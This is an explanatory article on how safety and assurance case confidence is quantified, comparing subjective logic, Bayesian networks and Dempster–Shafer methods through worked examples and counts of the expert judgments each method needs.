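# Eliciting conditional probabilities and opinions for confidence in safety arguments

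## Safety arguments and the judgments behind them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways, oil platforms, nuclear plants, military equipment and cars. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a series of industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. These led to the recommendation that someone be required to argue explicitly that such a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a more recent use of safety cases, for the most capable AI systems.

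A safety argument has a single top claim, typically "the system is acceptably safe". A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is supported by premises, which are lower claims or pieces of evidence. The lower claims have premises of their own, and this continues down to test reports, analyses and field records. Each move from a set of premises to the claim they support is an inference step.

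Who writes a safety case varies. The UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), describes one arrangement. A contractor often writes the case and keeps it up to date, while the project member with formal responsibility for safety owns it. A project safety committee reviews the summary report, together with an independent safety auditor if the project has one. The responsible member then authorises it, and for some systems a regulator must also give approval. The person who signs needs a short account of why the system is safe, while the regulator needs much more technical detail. A case may run to a few pages for low-risk equipment or fill the extensive files required for a nuclear licence.

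### Drawing the argument

Many safety cases include a diagram of the argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used notation for these diagrams, originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines six core elements.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | System X can tolerate single component failures |
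| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | Argument over all hazards |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Background for reading a goal or strategy | The list of known hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author leaves without support | The hazard list is complete |
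| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for a goal or strategy | A standard permits this approach |

Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. A simple case might start from the goal "the system is acceptably safe to operate", pass through the strategy of arguing over every hazard, and split into one goal per hazard, each with its own evidence. The assumption that the hazard list is complete is attached to the strategy. This assumption matters a lot because if somebody missed a hazard, every goal below the strategy could be true and the system still unsafe.

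A solid arrow is the author's assertion that the lower goals, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. SCSC stresses that drawing the arrow doesn't make the assertion true. The same standard treats safety arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. GSN has no symbol for how probable the conclusion is, so two identical arrows can represent a nearly conclusive inference and a speculative one. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, observe that the notation leaves such matters to expert judgment, including how to combine several supports and what to do with conflicting evidence.

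### Good evidence, weak step

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, consider the claim that a software component implements a requirement and the evidence that it passed its tests. The evidence does not guarantee that the claim is true, because testing tries only some of the possible inputs, the tools can produce false positives, and people can misread the results. Faulty tools and misreadings are reasons to doubt the evidence itself. Incomplete testing raises a different doubt, since the component can fail on an untested input even when the results are accurate.

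Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, build this division into the argument. A "measured" claim records what the evidence is, for instance that the tests exercised the software's structure to a specified level. A "useful" claim then states what the evidence means for safety, here that the software contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that a fault could activate. Someone can check the measured claim against the test records. Inferring the useful claim from it requires a theory of testing and certain conditions, such as that the engineers measured coverage on the code that runs and not on the source code. Bloomfield and Rushby put these conditions into a sideclaim, a separate claim about when the step is valid.

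A warrant is the reason why premises support a claim. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument, which heavily influenced early GSN. A warrant can fail even when every premise is true. In an example from SCSC, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. If the road turns out to be private, that conclusion no longer follows, even though the speed reading is correct. The possibility that the road is private is a defeater, which is a doubt that would undermine a claim, its evidence or an inference step if it were true.

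Reviewers easily criticize sound evidence when they actually object to how the author uses it. GSN has an optional marker, a small solid square, that helps separate the two objections. It points to a separate argument about whether an item is trustworthy when placed on an element, or about whether the item is appropriate there when placed on an arrow. In the standard's insulin pump example, one worry is that the design document might be the wrong version, which concerns trustworthiness. Another is that patients may have altered their pumps, so that even a flawless document no longer describes the devices in use, which concerns appropriateness.

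Evidence can also be accurate and relevant but nearly worthless. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the methodology that Bloomfield and Rushby build on, requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and not merely to support the claim. One gauge of this is Good's measure, log[P(E|C) / P(E|not C)], which compares how likely the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how likely it is if C is false. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a test suite passes 99% of correct components and 90% of faulty ones. If an assessor is 50% confident that a component is correct, a pass should raise that confidence to only about 52%. If the suite passed only 5% of faulty components, a pass should raise it to about 95%, even though the report would read "all tests passed" in both cases.

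### One step in numbers

Confidence here means a degree of belief that a claim is true. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides the methods for assessing it into qualitative ones, such as searching for defeaters, and quantitative ones, which use Bayesian inference, Dempster–Shafer belief functions, subjective logic and other mathematical methods. Bloomfield and Rushby express confidence as a subjective probability, which is an assessor's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true rather than a measured frequency. They prefer an estimate that several assessors have agreed on.

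For a claim C with one premise A, the calculation is short:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

P(A) is confidence in the premise. P(C|A), the positive conditional, is the probability of the claim if the premise is true. P(C|not A), the negative conditional, is the probability of the claim if the premise is false. The rule follows from the law of total probability. C can be true either with A or without it, and the probabilities of these two cases add up to P(C). Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, calls the operation deduction and presents it as the probabilistic counterpart of the logical rule "if A then C; A; therefore C".

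Let C be "the component implements its requirement" and A be "the version about to ship passed the full test suite". The assessor has seen the test record but isn't certain that it belongs to this version, and so gives A a probability of 0.9. If A is true, the assessor puts C at 0.75, since the suite is not exhaustive. If A is false, because the component failed a test or because the record belongs to an older version, the assessor puts C at 0.25. Then

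P(C) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Now suppose the team tracks down the paperwork and removes all doubt about A. Confidence in C rises only to 0.75, the positive conditional. If the team instead leaves the doubt about A unresolved but improves the test suite until a pass justifies 0.95 confidence in C, overall confidence rises to 0.88. Confidence in C always lies between the two conditionals, and the gap between them determines how much it changes with confidence in A. In the original example the gap is 0.5, so each 0.1 change in confidence in A changes confidence in C by 0.05. If the two conditionals were equal, A would be irrelevant to C.

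Herd and colleagues treat the pair of conditional probabilities as the formal warrant of the step, separate from confidence in the premise. The negative conditional, P(C|not A), is the harder one to estimate. Nešić and colleagues describe probabilities for false-premise cases as "at best difficult, and typically impossible to estimate reliably". A careless value can leave unjustified confidence in the claim. If the assessor had put P(C|not A) at 0.6, confidence in the claim would stay at 0.6 even after everyone learned that the component had never passed its tests.

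The arithmetic also produces a number for any two claims, whether or not the step from one to the other makes sense. This is one reason why *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls the results of probabilistic methods questionable when nobody has separately analysed whether the argument is sound.

Many methods use a Bayesian network to carry the calculation through a whole argument. This is a graph of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for each combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. In a safety argument, the variables are claims, and the parents of a claim are usually its premises. The table for C above has two rows, 0.75 for A true and 0.25 for A false, and the number of rows grows quickly as a claim gains premises. Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini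 (1995) proposed such networks in *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* to make explicit the reasoning behind what is called "engineering judgement".

### Opinions: a probability and how much lies behind it

A reader given only the number 0.75 can't tell how much evidence supports it. The assessor may have seen a hundred similar components in service, or only two, or may just have felt that 0.75 sounded about right. Jøsang contrasts two estimates of 0.5, one that a fair coin will land heads and one that there is life on a planet in some particular solar system. The coin estimate rests on solid knowledge, while the other rests on almost none.

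Subjective logic represents confidence in a claim as an opinion, written (b, d, u, a), instead of a single probability. Belief b is the weight supporting the claim, disbelief d is the weight against it, and uncertainty u is the weight committed to neither. These three sum to 1. The base rate a is the claim's probability before any evidence. When a calculation needs a single figure, the expected probability is b + a·u, so the base rate determines how much of the uncommitted weight counts in the claim's favour.

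Where there are observations, the opinion follows from counting. With r positive and s negative observations,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W is the prior weight, normally 2 for a true-or-false claim, and it determines how much evidence is needed to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the assessor finds ten earlier components that passed the same suite, and eight turned out to implement their requirements while two did not. Then b = 8/12, d = 2/12 and u = 2/12, or about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.75, which is the positive conditional from the earlier example.

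Every opinion with some uncertainty in it corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values between 0 and 1 that the true probability might take. Its two parameters are α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W, and its mean, α/(α + β), equals the expected probability of the opinion. With no observations and a base rate of 0.5 the curve is flat. As observations accumulate it narrows to a peak. Other track records lead to the same 0.75:

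| Good / bad components | b | d | u | Expected probability | Beta curve | Chance that the true probability is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Beta(3, 1) | 12.5% |
| 8 / 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 | Beta(9, 3) | about 3% |
| 89 / 29 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.75 | Beta(90, 30) | practically nil |

The fifth column doesn't show an important difference between the three records. After two good components, there is still a one in eight chance that a pass is right less than half the time, but after 118 components that chance is negligible.

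The base rate also needs to be chosen with care, because 0.5 is only a default. In Jøsang's example, a stranger walks into a clinic. The doctor knows nothing about the patient before an examination, but it would be silly to put the chance of a given infectious disease at one half when population statistics show that it is far lower. If the base rate in the table were 0.1, the expected probability in the first row would fall from 0.75 to 0.55, while the last row would barely change, to 0.74.

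### When there is nothing to count

Projects rarely have ten earlier components with the same test suite and a known outcome, because many systems are new or one of a kind. Data for the negative conditional are even scarcer, since a project seldom ships components that failed their tests to see how they perform. When those data are sparse, Herd and colleagues advise starting with a cautious opinion that has high disbelief, and recording the choice in writing. When there are no counts at all, someone with relevant experience has to supply the judgment.

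Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining such judgments from experts in a form that a calculation can use. It covers what to ask, how to word it, and how to turn the answer into a probability or an opinion. Herd and colleagues suggest that experts choose from calibrated verbal categories for likelihood and confidence, which a published mapping then converts into b, d, u and a. Bloomfield and Rushby recall two cases that illustrate the practical need for a procedure. Planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the confusion contributed to the failure. In the case of the Challenger space shuttle, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers expressed serious doubts in words about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold.

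## What experts are asked at each inference step

To judge an inference step, an expert has to make an assumption about its premises and then consider what follows. *Conditional Reasoning with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2008) traces this approach to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose test for "if x, then y" is to add x to your beliefs temporarily and ask whether you would then believe y. For a step with one premise, the expert runs the test twice, once assuming the premise is true (the positive conditional) and once assuming it is false (the negative conditional). Neither answer should depend on how strongly the expert actually believes the premise, because the calculation includes that belief separately.

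When a claim rests on two or more premises, it is less obvious what the expert should suppose. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of a claim that a system is fit for use. Its premises are that the tests are conclusive and that engineers have carried out formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. An expert could suppose both premises true, suppose only one true, or consider each as though the other didn't exist. Confidence models differ on which of these the expert should do, and the same beliefs can lead to different confidence in the claim depending on the model.

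### Joining the premises first

In Herd and colleagues' method, someone first classifies the inference step to determine how to join its premises into a single opinion. The expert then gives one pair of conditional opinions for the joined premise.

| Way of joining | When it applies | What the expert supposes true, then false | Example result (b, d, u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | The claim needs every premise | Both premises hold | (0.49, 0.37, 0.14) |
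| Disjunction | Any one premise is enough | At least one premise holds | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Fusion | The premises are separate sources of evidence on the same point | The point that both sources address is true | (0.71, 0.22, 0.07) |

The last column joins the same two opinions each time, (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) and (0.57, 0.30, 0.13), with base rates of 0.5. Disbelief in a conjunction is d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, since one false premise is enough to sink it. Belief in a disjunction is b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂ for the mirror-image reason. Cumulative fusion, the version for independent sources, gives more weight to the source with less uncertainty:

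b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂), u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂).

Depending on how the step is classified, belief ranges from 0.49 to 0.90 before the expert has answered any conditional questions. That classification is itself a judgment, and often a debatable one. Guiochet and colleagues, for example, treat tests and verification as independent supports for the fit-for-use claim, but a regulator might well insist on both.

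Someone also has to decide whether the sources are independent. If they aren't, Herd and colleagues switch to averaging fusion, which doesn't treat a second source as additional evidence. In the example, averaging fusion leaves uncertainty at 0.13, while cumulative fusion cuts it to 0.07. They concede that the sources in an argument often aren't independent, for instance when several metrics rely on the same dataset. Jøsang adds that whatever the sources have in common may lie outside the model, where it is hard to notice.

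### From the premise to the claim

The deduction operator computes an opinion on the claim C from the two conditional opinions and the opinion on the premise P, which may be a single premise or several joined together. For a true-or-false claim, Jøsang's procedure amounts to four steps.

1. Convert each opinion to its expected probability, b + a·u, and apply the ordinary formula for P(C) from the previous section.
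2. Work out the opinion on C that would follow from knowing nothing about P. The base rate of P fixes its expected probability. Its uncertainty, u₀, is as large as possible, provided that belief doesn't fall below the smaller of the two conditional beliefs, or disbelief below the smaller of the two conditional disbeliefs.
3. Calculate the uncertainty of the claim: u(C) = b(P)·u(C|P) + d(P)·u(C|not P) + u(P)·u₀.
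4. Subtract a·u(C) from the expected probability in step 1 to get belief. Disbelief is whatever remains.

Suppose that the opinion on a piece of evidence is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the positive conditional is (0.95, 0, 0.05) and the negative conditional is (0, 1, 0), again with base rates of 0.5. The expected probabilities are 0.85 for the evidence, 0.975 for the claim if the evidence holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the claim comes to 0.85 × 0.975 = 0.829. If nobody knew anything about the evidence, the claim would have an expected probability of 0.5 × 0.975 = 0.4875. Belief can be as low as zero here, so uncertainty has to supply all of that figure. This makes u₀ = 0.4875 / 0.5 = 0.975. Then

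u(C) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.975 = 0.1375,

and belief is 0.829 − 0.5 × 0.1375 = 0.76. The claim gets the opinion (0.76, 0.10, 0.14).

The result is a mixture of three opinions, with a weight of 0.8 on the positive conditional, 0.1 on the negative conditional, and 0.1 on the know-nothing opinion from step 2. If the inputs contain no uncertainty, the third opinion disappears and the operator gives the ordinary probability calculation.

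### A worked argument

Herd and colleagues apply this to a small argument with seven goals, G1 to G7. The top goal, G1, needs both G2 and G3. G2 is the claim that the designers have dealt with a particular hazard, and G4 and G5 support it redundantly, which makes that step a fusion. G3 holds if either of the two alternative safety measures described in G6 and G7 works. Evidence Sn1 supports G4, Sn2 supports G6, and Sn3 supports G7, but G5 has no evidence. Assumption A1 is attached to G1.

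Herd and colleagues give every support link the same pair of conditionals as in the calculation above. The positive one, (0.95, 0, 0.05), expresses strong but incomplete trust in the step. The negative one is full disbelief, a cautious choice that treats the premises as necessary for the claim. The paper then varies the evidence across three scenarios. In the first, nothing is known about any of it, and in the second, all of it is certain. In the third, "partial confidence", Sn1 is (0.9, 0, 0.1), Sn2 is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and Sn3 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

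| Goal | Rests on | Partial confidence | Full confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | Sn1 | (0.86, 0.00, 0.14) | (0.95, 0.00, 0.05) |
| G5 | No evidence | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) |
| G6 | Sn2 | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) | (0.95, 0.00, 0.05) |
| G7 | Sn3 | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) | (0.95, 0.00, 0.05) |
| G2 | G4 fused with G5 | (0.82, 0.00, 0.18) | (0.91, 0.00, 0.09) |
| G3 | G6 or G7 | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) | (0.95, 0.00, 0.05) |
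| G1 | G2 and G3 | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) | (0.86, 0.00, 0.14) |

With no knowledge of the evidence, the published result is full uncertainty, (0, 0, 1), for every goal. (Jøsang's formula gives a trace of disbelief instead, 0.025 at a single link, because the negative conditional is harsher than the positive one is generous. It also puts G2 about 0.01 lower than in the table.)

At a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability of G1 in the three scenarios is 0.50, about 0.85 and 0.93. The third scenario is the most informative because its evidence is perfect, so any loss of belief comes from the experts' answers about the inference steps. Belief in that scenario falls from 0.95 at G4 to 0.91 at G2 and 0.86 at G1, and the difference becomes uncertainty. A team in this position would gain nothing by rechecking its test records and would have to strengthen the reasons why one claim supports the next.

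The table also shows how much the result depends on the way support is combined. Sn3 is weak, with disbelief of 0.3, but very little of that disbelief reaches G3 because the other safety measure would also have to fail. G5 contributes nothing to G2 because it is fully uncertain, and fusing an opinion with full uncertainty leaves the opinion unchanged. G2 therefore rests on a single line of evidence, although its support looks redundant in the diagram.

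### What if an assumption fails?

So far, the result for G1 is conditional on A1 being true. Herd and colleagues let an analyst carry this condition upwards, so that every higher claim reads "given A1". But someone deciding whether to approve the system usually wants an unconditional answer, which requires a further deduction with A1 as its premise. The opinion already calculated for G1 becomes the positive conditional, and the expert supplies the negative one by stating how confident they are in G1 if A1 is false. The analyst then marks A1 as used up so that nobody discounts for it again higher in the argument. In an earlier paper, Herd et al. (2024) treat the whole problem of safety assurance this way, as a deduction from assumptions to guarantees.

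The new question is hard to answer if, for example, A1 is the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. If the list turns out to be incomplete, an expert could judge that the system is unsafe, which is full disbelief, (0, 1, 0), or that the argument no longer shows anything either way, which is full uncertainty, (0, 0, 1). With the partial-confidence result for G1 and an opinion on A1 of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), one of the values that Herd and colleagues try, the first answer turns G1 into roughly (0.44, 0.35, 0.21), with an expected probability of 0.55. The second gives (0.48, 0.03, 0.49), with an expected probability of 0.72. The second answer seems closer to the truth, since a missing hazard might be harmless or covered by an existing safeguard.

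Herd and colleagues find that as confidence in A1 falls, confidence in G1 falls too and becomes less precise. They label their most pessimistic case, (0, 1, 0), "full uncertainty", but also correctly describe it as total disbelief. Since they confused the two in a worked example, experts filling in a form probably will too.

### Figures that run in the wrong direction

The conditional probabilities in the worked argument are illustrative. On a real project, the available figures are often probabilities of the evidence given the claim, but the deduction requires the probability of the claim given the evidence. For example, testers may know how often a test suite passes correct components and how often it passes faulty ones.

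Jøsang shows how badly things can go wrong when people confuse the two. In his example, a medical test detects 99.99% of infections and gives a false alarm for only 0.1% of healthy people. If 1% of a population is infected, a person who tests positive has a 91% chance of being infected. If 0.01% of the population is infected, the chance is only 9%, with exactly the same test. Bayes' rule converts one direction into the other, using the base rate a:

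P(C|E) = a·P(E|C) / [a·P(E|C) + (1 − a)·P(E|not C)].

For the suite described earlier, which passes 99% of correct components and 5% of faulty ones, a base rate of 0.5 gives a positive conditional of 0.95 and a negative conditional of about 0.01. The experts don't have to imagine a failed component and guess how likely it is to be correct, because the negative conditional follows from the pass rates and the base rate. They do have to agree on the base rate, since raising it to 0.9 changes the two conditionals to 0.99 and 0.09. Jøsang notes that the base rate for something that can happen only once often rests on intuition and can itself introduce error.

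### Judging each premise by itself

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A Subjective Logic-based approach for assessing confidence in assurance case*, use the same operators but apply deduction at a different point. As Herd and colleagues describe it, their model has four templates: one-to-one, conjunctive, disjunctive and alternative. In the disjunctive and alternative templates, the model applies a separate deduction to each premise, then combines the results by disjunction or fusion. For the fit-for-use claim, the expert would consider the tests alone, supposing them conclusive and then inconclusive, and do the same for the verification, without having to imagine the two together. For networks in which a claim has several parents, Jøsang similarly describes deducing an opinion from each parent and then fusing the opinions.

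The order of disjunction and deduction can change the answer considerably. Suppose both premises are certain and the expert's positive conditional is weak, (0.6, 0, 0.4). If disjunction comes first, the joined premise is also certain, and belief in the claim is 0.6. If deduction comes first, each premise gives a separate opinion with belief 0.6, and the disjunction of these opinions has belief 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

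Neither figure is right in general. The 0.84 is reasonable if the doubts about the two steps are unrelated, so that one step may well succeed where the other fails. But if the expert mainly worries that the specification leaves out a requirement, the second step adds little, because tests against that specification and a proof that the design satisfies it would both miss the problem. Herd and colleagues similarly object that deducing first and joining last assumes that splitting up the claim introduces no uncertainty of its own. Their final deduction allows for that uncertainty. Yuan and colleagues also allow for it in their conjunctive template, which has deductions both before and after the joining, so the expert has to judge each premise separately and the whole set as well.

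Yuan and colleagues extended a simpler model from *Representing confidence in assurance case evidence* (Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015). That paper represented confidence as Beta distributions and combined them with a logical OR and a consensus operator, a forerunner of cumulative fusion. It concluded that real safety cases might need more complex operators. The German research institute fortiss built Duan and colleagues' approach into a modelling tool, described in its *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*. The approach requires little of the expert. Each goal is labelled with the number of defeaters ruled out and the total number listed, such as 15/29 for the top goal in the example.

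People can answer "have you ruled this out?" much more easily than they can estimate a conditional opinion. But a plain count of these doubts, or defeaters, gives a trivial one the same weight as a devastating one. In an example in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), the defeater counts yield belief of 0.4, disbelief of 0.56 and uncertainty of only 0.03. That is a strange result if most of the remaining defeaters are doubts nobody has examined yet, because an unexamined doubt is a reason for uncertainty, not disbelief.

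### Weighing logical rules

In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) write the relation between premises and claim as a set of logical rules, and the expert judges how far to trust each rule. Their calculation uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Guiochet and colleagues illustrate the theory with an indicator light. An observer might assign 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off", where the 0.3 reflects the observer's uncertainty about which state the light is in.

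Likewise, if an expert gives the rule "if the tests are conclusive, the system is fit for use" a weight of 0.95, the remaining 0.05 means that the rule may not apply, and it doesn't count against the claim. The set of rules depends on the type of step.

| Type of step | Rules in favour of the claim | Rules against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | If all premises hold, so does the claim | If this premise fails, so does the claim (one rule per premise) |
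| Disjunctive | If this premise holds, so does the claim (one rule per premise) | If all premises fail, so does the claim |
| Hybrid | Both kinds | Both kinds |

For a single premise, the standard way of combining independent Dempster–Shafer judgments reduces to two multiplications. Belief in the claim is belief in the premise times the weight of the favourable rule, and disbelief in the claim is disbelief in the premise times the weight of the unfavourable rule. With the earlier evidence, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and weights of 0.95 and 1, belief is 0.76, disbelief is 0.10 and uncertainty is 0.14. The subjective-logic deduction gave the same values to two decimal places.

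The agreement depends on the full-disbelief setting. A negative conditional opinion can also favour the claim, because an expert may think that a system is probably fit for use even if one of its test reports is worthless. The expert cannot express this positive view through the rules and can at most give the unfavourable rule a low weight, which the model records as uncertainty.

However, the rules let an expert weight each premise's failure separately, whereas Herd and colleagues use one negative conditional for every case in which at least one premise of a conjunction fails. Suppose that inconclusive tests would almost defeat the fit-for-use claim, while missing verification would only be a serious gap. With separate rules, the expert can give these failures weights of 0.9 and 0.5. If disbelief is 0.10 in the tests and 0.30 in the verification, disbelief in the claim is 1 − (1 − 0.09)(1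 − 0.15) = 0.23. With both weights at 1, it would be 0.37.

Hybrid steps are for premises that give some support alone and more together. They allow the most nuance, but their rules can contradict one another. For example, an expert might give 0.7 to "if the tests are conclusive, the system is fit for use" and 0.6 to "without verification, it is not". If the tests are certainly conclusive and nobody has done the verification, both rules apply with a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and to that extent the expert has endorsed a contradiction. Dempster's original rule of combination discards the contradictory share and scales up the rest. In this case, that leaves belief of 0.48, disbelief of 0.31 and uncertainty of 0.21. These figures don't show the contradiction, so an analyst ought to see the 0.42 as well.

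The word "if" can also mislead experts. In elementary logic, "if T, then C" means "either T is false or C is true", so it is true whenever T is false. An expert who gives the tests only a 10% chance of being conclusive, and the claim a 50% chance if they are, should give this logical statement a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the conditional probability of the claim, given conclusive tests, is only 0.5. Experts therefore have to apply Ramsey's test here too and suppose the premise is true, whatever they think of it. Idmessaoud and colleagues use an elicitation procedure that converts experts' answers into numbers, and they also offer a purely qualitative version of the model.

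Guiochet and colleagues had earlier asked experts even fewer questions. They assumed that the evidence in a safety case cannot be false, which removes disbelief from the calculation. For a single premise, the expert provides one number, p, for trust in the step, and confidence in the claim is p times confidence in the premise. The expert doesn't have to judge what follows if the premise is false, but a failed test can then only leave the reader uncertain about the claim and can't count as evidence against it.

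### A question for every combination

In a Bayesian network with a full conditional probability table, by contrast, the expert fills in every row of the table separately, so nobody has to classify the step as a conjunction or a disjunction. The figures below are invented for the fit-for-use claim, and the last two columns show which combinations would share an answer if the premises were joined first.

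| Tests conclusive? | Verification done? | Full table | Joined by disjunction | Joined by conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.98 | Positive conditional | Positive conditional |
| Yes | No | 0.85 | Positive conditional | Negative conditional |
| No | Yes | 0.80 | Positive conditional | Negative conditional |
| No | No | 0.30 | Negative conditional | Negative conditional |

If the tests are conclusive with probability 0.9, the verification is done with probability 0.7, and these two events are independent, the claim's probability is 0.63 × 0.98 + 0.27 × 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.91.

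Under a disjunction, the expert would have to replace 0.98, 0.85 and 0.80 with a single answer to the question "how likely is the claim if at least one premise holds?" The answer that reproduces 0.91 is 0.93, the average of the three weighted by how likely each combination of premises is. This answer depends on the likelihood of the premises, which the expert was supposed to leave out. If the probability of the verification drops to 0.2, the correct answer falls to 0.87, even though the expert's view of the step hasn't changed. Joining the premises first is safe only when the combinations that share an answer deserve about the same one. A full table avoids this problem because each row fixes the state of every premise.

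The number of questions doubles with every added premise, and some of them concern unfamiliar situations. An expert may never have come across a system with a completed proof and inconclusive tests, for example. *Support for argument structures review and assessment* criticises Bayesian-network methods because users need considerable expertise in such networks and have to supply a lot of input before reaching any conclusion. A plain table also holds single probabilities rather than opinions. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, extends the Bayesian-network method with tables that include defeaters (doubts about the argument), so the expert has even more circumstances to imagine.

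## How the number of judgments grows

Each added premise doubles the number of rows in a full conditional probability table, so a claim with n true-or-false premises needs 2ⁿ rows. For each row, the expert gives only the probability that the claim is true, since the probability that it is false is one minus that number.

Other methods need fewer answers. Judging each premise by itself takes a positive and a negative conditional per premise, or 2n in total. Noisy-OR and noisy-AND models generate the whole table from a formula. They need n + 1 answers: a link strength for each premise, which is how strongly it bears on the claim, and one leak for everything the listed premises leave out. Herd and colleagues join the premises first, so they need only one pair of conditionals however many premises there are. Nešić and colleagues keep only the case in which every premise is true and treat the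 result as a lower limit on confidence.

Under the Dempster–Shafer rules of Idmessaoud and colleagues, a conjunctive or disjunctive step with n premises needs n + 1 weights, one for each premise and one for all of them together. A hybrid step needs both sets, or 2n + 2 weights. This agrees with *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026), which gives a worst case of 2n + 3 decisions because it also counts the choice of step type.

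| What the expert judges | Count | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of premises (full table) | 2ⁿ | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Dempster–Shafer rules, hybrid step | 2n + 2 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| A pair for each premise | 2n | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Noisy-OR or noisy-AND | n + 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Dempster–Shafer rules, conjunctive or disjunctive step | n + 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| One pair for the joined premises | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
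| Only the case where all premises are true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two premises, the full table takes little work and needs fewer answers than the hybrid rules. With three premises, both methods need eight answers. Beyond that, the full table quickly comes to need more answers than any other method.

The table gives the number of judgments, but some judgments take more than one number. A probability takes one, while an opinion takes three: the base rate and any two of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A pair of conditional opinions therefore contains six numbers, more than the four probabilities in a full table for two premises. If a project fixes every base rate at 0.5, the pair contains four. If the base rates aren't fixed, filling a ten-premise table with opinions would take 3,072 numbers.

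### Long arguments and wide claims

Doubling the number of steps in an argument, if they are all the same size, doubles the number of answers needed under every method in the table. But each premise added to a single claim doubles the number of rows in that claim's full table. In an argument with 20 links between premises and claims, full tables need 40 rows if ten claims have two premises each, 128 if four claims have five each, 2,048 if two claims have ten each, and 1,048,576 if a single claim has all 20.

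Methods whose counts rise by a fixed amount per premise are much less sensitive to this arrangement. In a tree-shaped argument, every node except the top claim supports exactly one claim, so there is one fewer link than there are nodes. An analyst can then work out the number of link strengths from the number of nodes, without knowing how many premises each claim has.

Published safety cases give some idea of how large real arguments are. Diemert and Weber collected node counts for six arguments, including one about the Large Hadron Collider and one about a medical ventilator. The arguments range from 261 to 503 nodes and average 144 claims and 110 items of evidence. Most of the remaining nodes are defeaters. The paper derives 222 nodes that need support and 131 end points from these averages, then approximates them with a regular tree that is ten levels deep and has about 1.7 premises per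 claim. Assessing this tree takes up to 971 decisions with noisy-OR and noisy-AND, and up to 1,716 with the Dempster–Shafer rules. Both totals include choosing the type of each step and rating the evidence.

The paper's formula for the number of claims in such a tree, nʰ − 1 for h levels, is correct only when n is 2. The error makes little difference. A tree with 222 supported nodes and 131 end points has 352 links, which gives totals of 927 and 1,632 judgments.

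The averages also suggest that the doubling is a problem mainly in steps with many premises. With 352 links spread over 222 supported nodes, most steps could have only one or two premises, and full tables might then need as few as 704 rows in total. But Diemert and Weber warn that real arguments can have a few steps with many premises, even when most steps have few. The table for a single step with ten premises has 1,024 rows, which could be more than the tables for all the other steps combined.

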